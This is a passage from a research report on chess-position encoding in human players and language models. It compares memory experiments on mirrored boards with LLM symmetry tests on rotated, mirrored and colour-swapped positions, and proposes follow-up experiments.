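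The closest evidence on human players comes from memory experiments. Chase and Simon (1973) showed that masters could reconstruct positions from games much better than weaker players after a brief look, but had no such advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. They concluded that masters remember *chunks*, or familiar groups of pieces. Gobet and Simon's *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) corrected the result for random boards with a review of similar experiments, which found that strong players generally keep a small advantage there too.

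Psychologists disagreed about whether a chunk includes its location. A castled king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 has the same relations to its pawns as a king on b1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2. A player might store one general pattern for both, or two separate patterns. This disagreement resembles the one about whether language models use robust encoding or coordinate templates.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with 25 players, divided by rating into Masters, Experts and Class A players (the weakest group, though still strong amateurs). Each position came from an obscure game between masters and had about 25 pieces. Players saw it on a screen for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions were unchanged, while others had the colours swapped, the board mirrored left to right, or both. When questioned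 afterwards, none of the players appeared to have recognised the transformations.

Swapping the colours alone had no reliable effect, so the table combines the colour-swapped positions with the unchanged ones. It shows the average percentage of pieces that players put back correctly.

| Players | Unchanged or colour-swapped | Mirrored, with or without a colour swap | Loss (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
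| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 |
| Class A | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |

Mirroring the positions lowered the best players' scores the most in absolute terms, but every group lost about a fifth of its score. Masters still remembered mirrored positions better than Experts remembered ordinary ones. Mirroring mainly made players leave pieces out and had no clear effect on how many they put on the wrong squares.

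Familiarity could explain the difference between the two transformations. In 10,500 games that Gobet and Simon examined, more than 80% of both White's and Black's kings stood on the f-, g- or h-file after 20 moves. A colour swap leaves them on those files. A left–right mirror usually moves them to the a-, b- or c-file, where only about 8% of kings stood.

Gobet and Simon concluded that chess knowledge generally includes the precise location of the pieces. They describe earlier work by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma that supports this. When he swapped quarters of the board, players remembered the displaced quarters very badly, even though the pieces within each quarter kept the same arrangement. When he combined quarters from four different games, keeping each in its original part of the board, players remembered the result about as well as a real position. Players may have chosen to ignore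 the displaced quarters because they looked odd, but this objection does not apply to the combined positions.

Players have practical reasons to remember locations. In Gobet and Simon's example, a pawn on d2 protects a white bishop on e3, which controls nine squares on an otherwise empty board. If both pieces move three files to the right and four ranks up, to h7 and g6, the pawn still protects the bishop, but the bishop controls only one square. This argument doesn't extend to mirrored patterns, because a mirrored bishop controls as many squares as before. The loss on mirrored boards therefore seems to come mostly from unfamiliarity.

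### What the memory experiments imply for understanding

If masters' memories depend on location, location dependence alone cannot show that a player doesn't understand chess. Masters know what a castled king on b1 needs, even if they recognise it less quickly than one on g1. Gobet and Simon accept that masters also have general concepts, such as the fork (one piece attacking two others), and that both kinds of encoding may operate together. In their later account, some chunks grow into *templates*, which have a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typically from a familiar opening, and slots that the player can quickly fill with details of the current position. These templates are more flexible than the coordinate templates that this report discusses, although their cores are also tied to particular squares. *Expert Memory*, a comparison of four theories of how chess players remember positions,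 found that the template theory fitted the evidence best.

Partial success on altered positions does not by itself show that a system uses general concepts. As part of the same experiments, Gobet and Simon ran a computer simulation that learned location-specific chunks from several thousand grandmaster positions and had no general concepts. Averaged over simulated memories of different sizes, it recalled 65.4% of the pieces in unchanged positions, 63.2% after a colour swap and 53.3% after a left–right mirror. It never exceeded 23.4% on random positions. Its average loss from mirroring was 11.4 percentage points, close to the players' 10.3.

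A memory containing only patterns tied to particular squares can handle most of a mirrored board, because many small patterns occur on both sides in ordinary games. A language model that relied on similar fragments might also do moderately well on mirrored positions. A moderate drop in performance would therefore be compatible with either encoding the board or matching familiar coordinates, and even the absence of a drop on colour-swapped positions would be only weak evidence that the model encodes the board.

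Recall is a different task from evaluation, however. Players saw each position for five seconds and did not have to judge who was winning or choose a move. Mirroring could well affect quick judgements, since Gobet and Simon's *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) argues that rapid pattern recognition is essential for evaluating the positions at the end of a search. With more time, a player can also work out what the pieces attack and defend, which does not depend on having seen the pattern before. A direct human comparison would have masters evaluate positions and their mirror images, both at a glance and with time to think.

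## Symmetry tests on general language models

Hu and colleagues ran the main symmetry test of general language models in chess, but the two versions of their study reach different conclusions. In the first version, from December 2025, they singled out OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as an accurate model whose judgement deteriorates sharply on rotated boards. In the revision, from November 2026, they report that all six models fail on rotated boards. The first conclusion depended on how they treated missing or extreme answers.

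### The models, the positions and the prompt

Besides GPT-5.1, the study covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Turbo, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, all current in late 2025. Each model evaluated seven sets of 500 items.

| Set | Input | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour swap | A position and its colour swap | Same size, opposite sign |
| Rotation | A pawnless position and its 180° rotation | Same evaluation |
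| Mirror | A position and its left–right mirror | Same evaluation |
| Format | A FEN and a prose description of the same position | Same evaluation |
| One move apart | Two positions with similar FENs but different engine evaluations | Different evaluations |
| Forced move | A position with a single winning or saving move | Evaluation close to the engine's |
| Illegal | An impossible position | No evaluation |

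The forced-move positions come from Lichess games. According to the first version, the researchers generated the rest by playing random legal moves from the starting position, so that models could not have memorised them. But the one example they print from the format set looks like an ordinary opening in which Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture.

Stockfish 16.1 provided the reference evaluations used to select pairs. Colour-swapped and rotated pairs were kept only if their evaluations nearly matched, and pairs of positions one move apart only if their evaluations clearly differed, by 100 cp in the first version's example.

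The prompt instructed the model to check silently that the position was legal, to consider material, king safety and forcing threats, and to convert its evaluation to White's point of view. The model then had to return only a centipawn score, White's chance of winning and an optional error message. For an illegal position, it had to leave both numbers blank. The FEN prompt even included a note that the board might appear rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped.

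The models could not write out their reasoning, so the results don't show what they could do with a written analysis. The researchers used a non-reasoning version of Grok because its reasoning mode took disproportionately long on chess. The prompt also let a model leave out the evaluation of a legal position if it was uncertain, so a *null answer* (one without an evaluation) can mean either that the model was uncertain or that it misjudged the position as illegal.

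Hu and colleagues count a pair as consistent if the two evaluations lie within 300 cp of each other, after reversing one sign for a colour swap. The *consistent share* is the number of consistent pairs divided by all 500, so null answers and failed requests count against the model. The first version proposed a limit of 50 cp for mirrored positions. Under the 300 cp limit, a model that answered +140 cp for both positions in a colour-swap pair would pass with a gap of 280 cp, even though it failed to reverse the sign.

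### Consistency on the four kinds of pair

| Model | Colour swap | Rotation | Mirror | Format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 2.8% | 73.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 3.2% | 65.2% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 1.6% | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 9.0% | 71.0% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 10.6% | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 3.6% | 27.2% | 59.8% |

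GPT-5.1, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the colour-swapped and mirrored pairs. Kimi matched them on the mirrored pairs but not on the colour-swapped ones. Gemini and Grok stayed below 43% on both. No model exceeded 10.6% on rotated pairs.

Some of these failures could be due to random variation, which the study did not measure. The format test provides a rough check, because a model whose answers varied widely between requests would also give different evaluations of the same position in two formats. GPT-5.1's evaluations differed by an average of 48 cp between formats, 181 cp between mirrored positions and 217 cp between colour-swapped ones. Claude's averages were 62, 196 and 199 cp. Random variation therefore probably explains little of their inconsistency, unless the positions in the format set were much easier to evaluate. Grok's evaluations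 differed by an average of 476 cp between formats and 517 cp between mirrored positions, so mirroring itself may have had little effect.

A high score on the format test is weak evidence of a robust encoding. The prose description names the same squares that the FEN encodes, so a coordinate template could apply to both. Counting the pieces would also give the same result for both.

The size of the mirror gaps is more informative because it suggests that GPT-5.1 and Kimi largely repeated their mistakes on the mirrored board. GPT-5.1's evaluations were 362 cp away from Stockfish's on average. If it had made independent errors of that size on the two halves of a mirrored pair, its two evaluations would typically have differed by about 500 cp. The actual gap was 181 cp. Kimi's gap was only 95 cp, although its average distance from Stockfish was 394 cp. The comparison is rough because the figures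 don't cover exactly the same positions.

The features the models relied on must then have been mostly unchanged by the reflection. The models may have read the board correctly but judged it badly, counted material, or habitually given scores too close to zero. A strict dependence on named squares fits this result less well.

### How GPT-5.1 came to look like the exception

The first version compared the models by their *stability error*, the mean gap in centipawns (cp) between two evaluations that should match. On rotated pairs, the error was 2,531 cp for GPT-5.1 and 627 cp for Claude. Since GPT-5.1 was also the second most accurate model, Hu and colleagues called it a "brittle specialist" that had memorised evaluations of standard positions. They described Claude and Kimi as robust reasoners.

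The mean gap leaves out every pair with a null answer or a failed request, because a gap requires two numbers. It also leaves out pairs with mate-level scores, the very large numbers that stand for a forced checkmate. The revision reports how many pairs that removed.

| Model | Mean rotation gap (cp) | Pairs in the mean | Consistent pairs | Pairs with mate-level scores | Unanswered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
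| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 | 16 | 274 | 178 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 | 45 | 68 | 345 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 | 18 | 178 | 272 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 8 | 258 | 210 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 53 | 9 | 387 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 14 | 9 | 125 |

Claude's mean error is calculated from fewer than a tenth of its pairs, while GPT-5.1's is calculated from almost three-quarters. The two means differ fourfold, but out of all 500 pairs, Claude was consistent on 16 and GPT-5.1 on 14.

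GPT-5.1 usually gave an ordinary number, even when it was wrong, so its errors counted toward the mean. Claude often gave a mate-level score, and those pairs were excluded. The gaps in Claude's 48 remaining pairs add up to about 30,000 cp. The prompt suggested ±30,000 for a forced mate, so counting a single pair that Claude scored as a forced mate on one board and nearly equal on the other would have roughly doubled that total. Five such pairs among the 274 would have raised Claude's mean above GPT-5.1's, even with GPT-5.1's nine mate-level pairs included at 30,000 cp each. The published counts don't show how many such pairs there were.

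The mate-level pairs could also hide some agreement. They are counted separately, so a pair in which a model gave +30,000 to both boards is not counted as consistent. If every mate-level pair agreed in this way, Claude's consistent share on rotation would rise from 3.2% to 58.0% and DeepSeek's from 1.6% to 53.2%, while GPT-5.1's would reach only 4.6%. The assumption is surely too generous, but it shows that the very low shares are less certain for models that gave many mate-level scores. Under the same assumption for the other sets, all six models still do worse on rotation than on the colour swap or the mirror.

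The revision removes the contrast between GPT-5.1 and the other models, but GPT-5.1 still did poorly, failing to meet the 300 cp limit on 352 of the 366 pairs included in its mean.

Counting failures instead of averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because a model that rarely gives two usable numbers has few opportunities to fail. The first version counted 1,544 consistency failures for GPT-5.1 and 552 for DeepSeek across its tests, and suggested that DeepSeek's developers had probably trained the model on transformed boards. But DeepSeek was consistent on only eight rotated pairs, the fewest of any model.

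Missing answers also affect the mirror results. Kimi's mean gap of 95 cp was by far the smallest, and the first version described its representation of the board as highly symmetric. But Kimi left 109 of the 500 mirrored pairs incomplete and was consistent on 355, fewer than GPT-5.1 (366) or DeepSeek (380). In 87 of the incomplete pairs, it evaluated only one board. Some of these may have been technical failures. The rest are also inconsistencies, since the model treated one board as suitable for evaluation and its mirror image as unsuitable.

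The first version also misread one of its two detailed examples. White could capture Black's queen for nothing, and Stockfish gave +871 cp. Gemini gave +8,500 cp, then −30,000 cp for the colour-swapped position. A negative score is correct there because the swap gives Black the winning position, but Hu and colleagues described the change as a collapse from victory to defeat, with a difference of 38,500 cp. With the sign reversed, the gap is 21,500 cp, which is still enormous, but Gemini identified the winner both times. The revision uses row 124, where Claude and Kimi did keep the wrong sign.

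### Accuracy and pairs that should differ

The first version presented stability as largely independent of accuracy, with GPT-5.1 as the main example. When rotation is excluded, stability and accuracy rank the models in almost the same order. The second column of the table below averages each model's stability errors on the colour-swap, mirror and format sets.

| Model | Mean distance from Stockfish (cp) | Mean stability error without rotation (cp) |
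| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 152 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 149 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 166 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 593 |

The only changes in order are between Claude and GPT-5.1 and between Gemini and Grok, and in both cases the two models' stability errors are nearly equal. These averages leave out unanswered pairs. Ranking the models by consistent share instead moves DeepSeek to first place, but the same four models remain well ahead of the other two. With only six models, this is modest evidence about language models in general, but it removes the apparent case of a highly accurate but unusually inconsistent model.

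Even Claude, the most accurate model overall, was off by more than the value of a knight on average. Part of that error may come from the reference evaluations, however. In one forced-move position, Black is in check and has a single legal reply, after which White runs out of useful checks and Black threatens mate. Stockfish gave −637 cp at depth 12, the depth that the researchers used to build the set, but found a forced mate in eight moves at depth 18. Gemini and DeepSeek answered −30,000 cp, which is far off according to the depth-12 result but correct according to the depth-18 result. GPT-5.1 and Kimi gave −900 cp, and Grok gave −1,560 cp. Claude answered 0 cp, which is wrong at either depth.

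The pairs of positions one move apart test the opposite ability, detecting a small change that matters. The average gap between a model's two evaluations was 298 cp for GPT-5.1, 318 cp for Claude, 329 cp for Kimi, 400 cp for DeepSeek, 559 cp for Gemini and 767 cp for Grok. The first version treated small gaps as good and praised GPT-5.1 for its consistency, even though the researchers had selected these pairs because Stockfish's evaluations differed. If small gaps are good, a model that failed to detect the move would rank first with a gap of 0 cp.

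To tell which models did well, one would therefore have to compare each change in a model's evaluation, including its direction, with the change in Stockfish's. The first version also included these gaps in its overall stability average, which rewarded models for ignoring the move.

### Rejecting illegal positions

The 500 illegal positions included boards with adjacent kings and boards with pawns on the first rank. Gemini rejected the most (96.0%) and DeepSeek the fewest (44.2%). But a model could reject every illegal position by refusing to evaluate anything, so the table compares these rates with the share of legal positions that went unanswered in the 1,000-position colour-swap set. A few of those went unanswered because the request failed.

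| Model | Illegal positions rejected | Legal positions without an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 82.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 2.4% |

GPT-5.1 separated legal from illegal positions best. Gemini rejected the most illegal positions but left seven times as many legal ones unanswered as GPT-5.1 did. DeepSeek evaluated nearly all the legal positions but rejected fewer than half of the illegal ones. Grok had a low rejection rate and the highest rate of unanswered legal positions.

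Detecting some violations requires little knowledge of the board. A white pawn on the first rank is a capital P after the last slash in the FEN, and an extra white king is a second capital K. Recognising that two kings on different ranks are adjacent requires working out their squares. An overall rejection rate combines both kinds of violation, so it is weak evidence that a model encodes the board.

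Models missed easy violations too. One position has a white pawn on g1, and the prompt told the models to look for pawns on the first rank. Gemini rejected the position and named the pawn. DeepSeek gave +10,000 cp and a 100% chance of winning for White, Grok gave +950 cp, GPT-5.1 gave +250 cp and Claude gave 0 cp. The request to Kimi failed.

### Tests with puzzles, pictures and other games

Unlike the first chess test, the second used two small models and gave them a great deal of special training. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) mainly studied image generators that draw a chess move on a picture of the board. For comparison, they trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on a million Lichess puzzles. Qwen3-8B received each position as a FEN, and Qwen3-VL-8B received a picture of the board without coordinates. Both had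 to answer with the move's starting and landing squares.

The researchers then transformed 2,000 test puzzles and measured how accuracy changed. They also tested two methods that rely only on memory. One copies the move from the most similar training position, and the other takes the most common move among the 16 most similar positions.

| Method | Accuracy on test puzzles | Change after colour swap (points) | Change after mirroring (points) |
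| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, FEN | 40.9% | +0.4 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, picture | 42.0% | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Nearest training position | 15.3% | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| Majority of 16 nearest | 23.6% | +0.2 | −7.0 |

The margins of error for the changes are at most 2.4 points, so mirroring had a real effect on both Qwen models, while the colour swap had no detectable effect. The copying methods show the same pattern, as did Gobet and Simon's players and simulation.

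Mirroring lowered accuracy by about as many points for the Qwen models as for the copying methods. But the Qwen models started higher, so they lost roughly 13% to 17% of their accuracy, against about a third for copying. The Qwen models seem to depend partly on where patterns usually occur, though less than a method that only looks up similar boards. Accuracy also fell when the boards were shown as pictures, so the loss cannot come only from the way FEN arranges the pieces in a line of text. However, both models still had to name squares in their answers, and a learned preference for certain square names could affect them equally.

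These figures compare average accuracy, not individual answers. A model might solve different puzzles before and after a transformation and still have the same average, so a change near zero doesn't imply that the model answers nearly all puzzles consistently.

Razlighi and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to changes that mattered. They removed one piece or moved it to a neighbouring square, without touching the squares involved in the original best move. They then used Stockfish to check whether that move was still best. When it was, Qwen3-8B kept its original move on 90.5% of boards. When another move had become clearly best, it still kept the old one on 65.6% of boards and found the new one on only 18.2%. The picture version kept the old move on 61.1% and found the new one on 21.6%. The copying methods kept the old move almost as often when it was wrong as when it was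 right. The Qwen models therefore responded to the altered board, but not nearly often enough.

This special training limits what the results imply about general models. Without it, the picture model performed worse than choosing legal moves at random, so a symmetry test of its accuracy would have been pointless.

The format test can also be extended to pictures. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models multiple-choice questions about the same material as text and as an image. A quarter of the questions concerned chess, with positions given as FENs or board diagrams, and the rest covered chemistry, music and networks. Across all four subjects, GPT-5 answered 80.4% of the questions correctly from text and 63.2% from images, and chose the same option both times on 62.7%. Two unrelated sets of answers with those accuracies would agree on about 53% of questions if the wrong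 answers were spread evenly over the remaining options, so GPT-5's agreement was only about ten percentage points above chance.

That is much weaker than GPT-5.1's 97.4% on FEN and prose, although the measures and most of the subjects differ. Tang and colleagues traced many errors to misreading, both in how models split notation into tokens and in how they described the images. Common visual changes to the images had little effect, but they left the position unchanged, so they do not replace a symmetry test.

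Go allows a cleaner test of rotation, since all orientations of its board are equivalent. *TsuGO* (2026) uses problems in which a player must save or capture a group of stones. The researchers mapped each answer on a transformed board back to the original coordinates and compared it with the model's original answer. On average, the models were consistent on 77.8% of problems after a colour swap, 64.4% after a horizontal reflection and 60.0% after a 180° rotation. Rotation was again the hardest, but consistency was only 4.4 points lower than for reflection, whereas in chess the models failed almost completely on rotated boards.

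When a position has two equally good moves, a model can choose one on the original board and the counterpart of the other on the transformed board without making a mistake. This complicates tests that compare moves, but not those that compare centipawn scores. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) therefore examined boards with a single best move separately. It used all 5,478 positions of noughts and crosses to test Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that had learned the game through trial and error with rewards. On pairs with a single best move, a policy that respected symmetry would score 100%, but the model fell far short on every subset. It did no better on families of related boards from its training than on families it had never seen, so unfamiliar boards alone cannot explain its inconsistency.

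No published chess symmetry test appears to cover the leading general models of late 2026. Hu and colleagues' revision still uses the models of late 2025, which answered without showing any analysis. It is unknown whether newer models, or models allowed to work through the position, would pass the rotation test.

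## What could explain the failures on rotated boards

The six models in Hu and colleagues' study gave null answers to 1,367 of 3,000 rotated positions (500 for each model), but to only 355 of the same positions before rotation. Neither number includes failed requests. In 1,324 of the 1,367 answers, the error message described the position as illegal or impossible. Of those messages, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, although every rotated position has exactly one king of each colour.

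These messages are about which pieces are on the board. A model can count White's kings in a FEN just by counting capital Ks, so a false report of a second king suggests that it misread the text before it made any judgement about the position.

In one message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "White has two kings (on d1 and e1)". A 180° rotation moves a piece from e8 to d1, so a black king still on its starting square would end up on d1. Claude might have mistaken that king for a white one because it stood on White's home rank, then added another on e1, where White's king usually stands. This is a guess based on a single message, but the raw answers are public, so anyone could compare the squares named in all 818 messages with the kings' actual squares.

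If the guess is right, the model relied on familiar coordinates even to read the board. That would be evidence against a robust encoding of rotated boards. But it would not show how the model evaluates a board it has read correctly, so it would only indirectly support the idea that the model uses templates linking pieces on particular squares to an evaluation.

However, the error messages may not give the real cause. The message comes last in the answer, so a model that answers without reasoning writes the null score before it explains it. The prompt also listed possible faults, with multiple kings first. The increase from 355 null answers to 1,367 is therefore better evidence than the reasons the models gave.

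GPT-5.1 usually gave a number for rotated boards, but it was much less accurate on them than on the originals. Its evaluations of the original positions differed from Stockfish's by 620 cp on average. On the 366 pairs with two ordinary scores, its two evaluations differed from each other by an average of 2,531 cp. Even if all its error on the originals had fallen on those pairs, its evaluations of the rotated positions must have been off by at least 1,600 cp on average. The model would be much less accurate on rotated boards if it relied on coordinate templates, but also if it misread rotated text. The other models gave too few pairs of ordinary scores for a similar calculation.

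### Deleted pawns and lost castling rights

Hu and colleagues deleted the pawns from randomly played positions, so a board in the rotation set can be crowded with pieces but have no pawns, which hardly ever happens in a real game. All six models evaluated these positions less accurately than those in the other sets, even before rotation. GPT-5.1's average error was 620 cp on them and 340 cp on the original positions of the colour-swap set.

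Missing pawns can't by themselves explain the extra null answers, because the positions had no pawns before rotation either. But rotation might cause more null answers on boards without pawns than on boards with them. Without pawns, an unrotated board may still have White's pieces near the bottom and Black's near the top, and rotation removes that clue as well. The mirror set can't test this because its positions still had their pawns, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the mirror and rotation results comes from the transformation and how much from the positions.

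Castling is a much weaker explanation. Rotation removed castling rights in 223 of the 500 pairs. If that had caused the failures, the other 277 pairs should mostly have passed, for a consistent share of around 55%, but the highest share was 10.6%. The mirror set lost castling rights in even more pairs (349 of 500), yet every model did much better on it. Removing the rights should also make false claims of illegality less likely, since no castling rights remain on which to base one.

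### The prompt and the single call

The prompt's list of faults, which also included pawns on the first or last rank and impossible castling rights, may have encouraged models to find faults that weren't there. But the models received the same instructions for the original positions, so the prompt alone can't have caused the difference.

The prompt's list of faults could still have affected how the models failed. A model that struggled with a rotated board might have called it illegal under this prompt and given a bad evaluation under another. GPT-5.1 usually evaluated both boards and still contradicted itself, which suggests that removing the list wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

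Calling each model only once per position probably doesn't explain the failures either. Random variation should affect original and rotated boards about equally, not produce almost four times as many null answers on one as on the other. Repeated calls would still show whether a model always misreads a particular board or only sometimes does.

### How FEN is split into tokens

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could contribute to miscounted kings. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to play chess and report in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* that its tokenizer merges some neighbouring letters in a FEN, such as `RK` and `PPP`, into single tokens and leaves others separate. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama also turns `pk` into one token, according to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025). Because `RK` and `K` are different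 tokens, the model has to learn that both indicate a white king.

Rotation reverses the characters within each rank, which turns `RK` into `KR` and may change how the tokenizer splits the text. But a left–right mirror does exactly the same thing. For the king and rook ending used earlier, the piece fields are:

- Mirror: `8/8/8/4k3/8/8/4K3/4R3`
- Rotation: `4R3/4K3/8/8/4k3/8/8/8`

The two texts contain the same eight groups in a different order, so they should produce nearly the same tokens. If awkward tokens were the main cause, mirrored boards should be about as hard to read as rotated ones. The missing pawns again prevent a direct comparison of the two sets.

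The order of the ranks can't be the whole explanation either. A colour swap also reverses that order, yet four of the six models were consistent on at least half of the colour-swapped pairs. After a colour swap, Black's pieces still tend to come first in the FEN, whereas a 180° rotation puts White's first. Hu and colleagues suggest that models have adapted to the usual order and misread the unfamiliar one, which fits the results better than tokenisation does.

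Researchers who train models specifically for chess can avoid the tokenisation problem. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess model whose input has a dot for each empty square, so every board takes 64 characters. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* used dots and single-character tokens with Llama and reported more stable training.

On the other hand, Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 positions as ordinary FENs, FENs with spaces between the characters, and text diagrams, and it performed similarly on all three. This is some evidence against a large effect of tokenisation, but it is not strong, because Qwen2.5 was so weak at chess before their training that any benefit from a better format might not have been visible.

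### Diagrams, piece lists and reasoning

A text diagram shows the board as eight lines of eight characters, with a dot for each empty square. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to write out the position after a given move. Its accuracy was 47.4% with diagrams and 3.9% with FEN. When they gave it a FEN and asked for the best move, it often drew a diagram before considering any moves.

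Part of that gap probably came from formatting, since the model also followed the required answer format less often with FEN. In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues removed this problem by training versions of Qwen3-8B on the task until they followed the format almost perfectly. The best version that went directly from one FEN to the next got 61.3% of positions completely right, compared with 91.2% for the best version that drew a diagram in between, with the same kind of input and output. The direct version got 93.0% of individual ranks right, so many of its wrong boards must have had only one or two wrong ranks.

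Diagrams made much less difference to the choice of moves. After training on 100,000 positions in one format, Qwen3-8B found the engine's best move 18.1% of the time with either FEN or diagrams. Two other experiments also found that no single format was always best:

- In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played games through a series of prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with a diagram made of letters than with one made of chess symbols, and another 6.7% better with FEN. The format hardly affected xAI's Grok 3 Mini.
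- *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for good moves. FEN, PGN and a combination of the two gave similar results.

The format seems to matter more for reproducing an exact board than for choosing a move. Falsely reporting a second king is an error in reproducing the board, so the next-position experiment is the more relevant one.

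Listing the pieces and their squares in the prompt also helps models answer chess questions. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested this in *ChessQA*, which has 3,500 questions. The list raised accuracy from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One set of 100 questions asks for that same list, so giving away the answer could account for up to 2.9 points of each gain. The rest of the gain suggests that misreading the board lowers these models' accuracy even in the usual orientation.

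Wen and colleagues found that reasoning helped more. Turning it on raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points, and GPT-5 improved from 44.0% to 79.3%. Even then, GPT-5 sometimes put a piece on the wrong square or added one that wasn't on the board.

Hu and colleagues tested six models, five of which answered without reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons by default but was consistent on only 3.6% of rotated pairs, so reasoning doesn't guarantee success on rotated boards. But Gemini also did poorly on the other sets, and in 144 calls across the study it reached its output limit without giving an answer. Because the models differ in more than whether they reason, comparing Gemini with the other five can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

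### What agreement between FEN and prose shows

The high consistency between FEN and prose suggests that the better models can extract much of the same information from an ordinary FEN as from a list of squares. *ChessArena* (2025) supports this more directly, reporting that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 identified most pieces correctly from FENs. A general inability to read FEN is therefore not a good explanation for the failures on rotated boards. The consistency isn't evidence against templates, however, because both formats put the same pieces on the same squares. The positions in this test also came from the first 8 to 20 single moves of real games, where templates should work particularly well.

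A more useful version of the format test would describe the rotated boards in prose, which has no runs of empty squares to count and no merged piece letters. If the models still reported extra kings, the way FEN is written could not be the main cause.

### A test that would separate the causes

Hu and colleagues propose repeating the rotation test on pawnless positions from real games, without castling rights, and adding rotations by 90° and 270°. Testing all eight orientations would be even better, because each changes different features of the text. Fluri and colleagues did this with chess engines.

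A left–right reflection reverses the text of each rank but leaves White's pieces at their usual end of the board. A top–bottom reflection with the colours unchanged moves White's pieces to the top but leaves the text of each rank intact. If models failed only on the top–bottom reflection, the position of the two armies would be the likely cause. Failure only on the left–right reflection would point to tokenisation.

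Most pawnless positions from real games are endings with few pieces, in which the kings may stand almost anywhere. A rotated ending can look much like other recorded endings, so a model that relied on templates might still pass. The test should also include the crowded boards from the original study that have no castling rights. Of the 500 boards that the models evaluated, 277 meet this condition, and the researchers generated 5,000 pairs in total.

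Each model would then evaluate every board in three ways: directly from the FEN, after naming the piece on every square, and from a correct piece list in the prompt. The third is needed because naming the pieces gives a model extra steps before it answers, which might help even if it had already read the board correctly. Researchers would run each model with and without reasoning and make each call five times. With 100 boards in eight orientations, this comes to 24,000 calls per model, four times as many as in the original study. A smaller experiment could test the effect of removing the list of faults from the prompt.

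| Result | Cause it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Models pass on real endings but fail on crowded boards in every orientation | Unusual positions |
| Models fail mainly when White's pieces are at the top | Reliance on the usual sides of the two armies |
| Models fail mainly when the text within ranks changes | Tokenisation |
| Models name the pieces wrongly but evaluate consistently from a correct list | Misreading the board |
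| Models name the pieces correctly but evaluate unfamiliar orientations less accurately | Coordinate templates in judgement |
| The same model fails without reasoning and passes with it | Too little computation before answering |
| Removing the list of faults turns null answers into consistent evaluations | The prompt |
| Repeated answers for one board vary as much as answers for different orientations | Random variation |

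The failures could have more than one of these causes. For example, a model might misread half of the rotated boards and misjudge many of the others. Researchers could use the piece lists to identify the boards that the model read correctly and calculate the evaluation error only for those.

Testing an open-weight model, which researchers can run on their own computers, would also help. Hu and colleagues accessed all six models through their providers' services, so they could not rule out that hidden instructions or filters affected the answers, especially for positions that looked illegal.

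### Training on transformed boards

An obvious remedy is to include rotated and reflected boards in training. Hu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it, and they do not know whether any of the six providers had already done it.

Some chess models do not need part of this training. In *Amadeus* (2026), the software flips the position whenever it is Black's turn, so the network always receives the board as if White were to move and does not have to learn colour-swap symmetry. Leela's input format probably has the same effect. This would not help with a 180° rotation that leaves the colours unchanged.

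In one training exercise, Kim and colleagues had a model write the characters of a rank in reverse order, which is what a left–right mirror does to the text. They mixed this with other text exercises, such as copying a rank or joining two ranks. The mixture improved the model's choice of moves less, and less consistently, than training on legal moves and the positions that follow them. However, they measured how often the model found the best move and did not test whether it treated mirrored boards alike.

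Even if training on rotated boards produced consistent answers, the model might only have learned a second set of templates. One could check this by training it on left–right and top–bottom reflections but not on 180° rotations, which combine the two. A model that had learned how each reflection affects the board should handle the combination. Quarter turns would be a harder test because they turn ranks into files, which breaks up the text of every rank.

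## Performance as positions become less familiar

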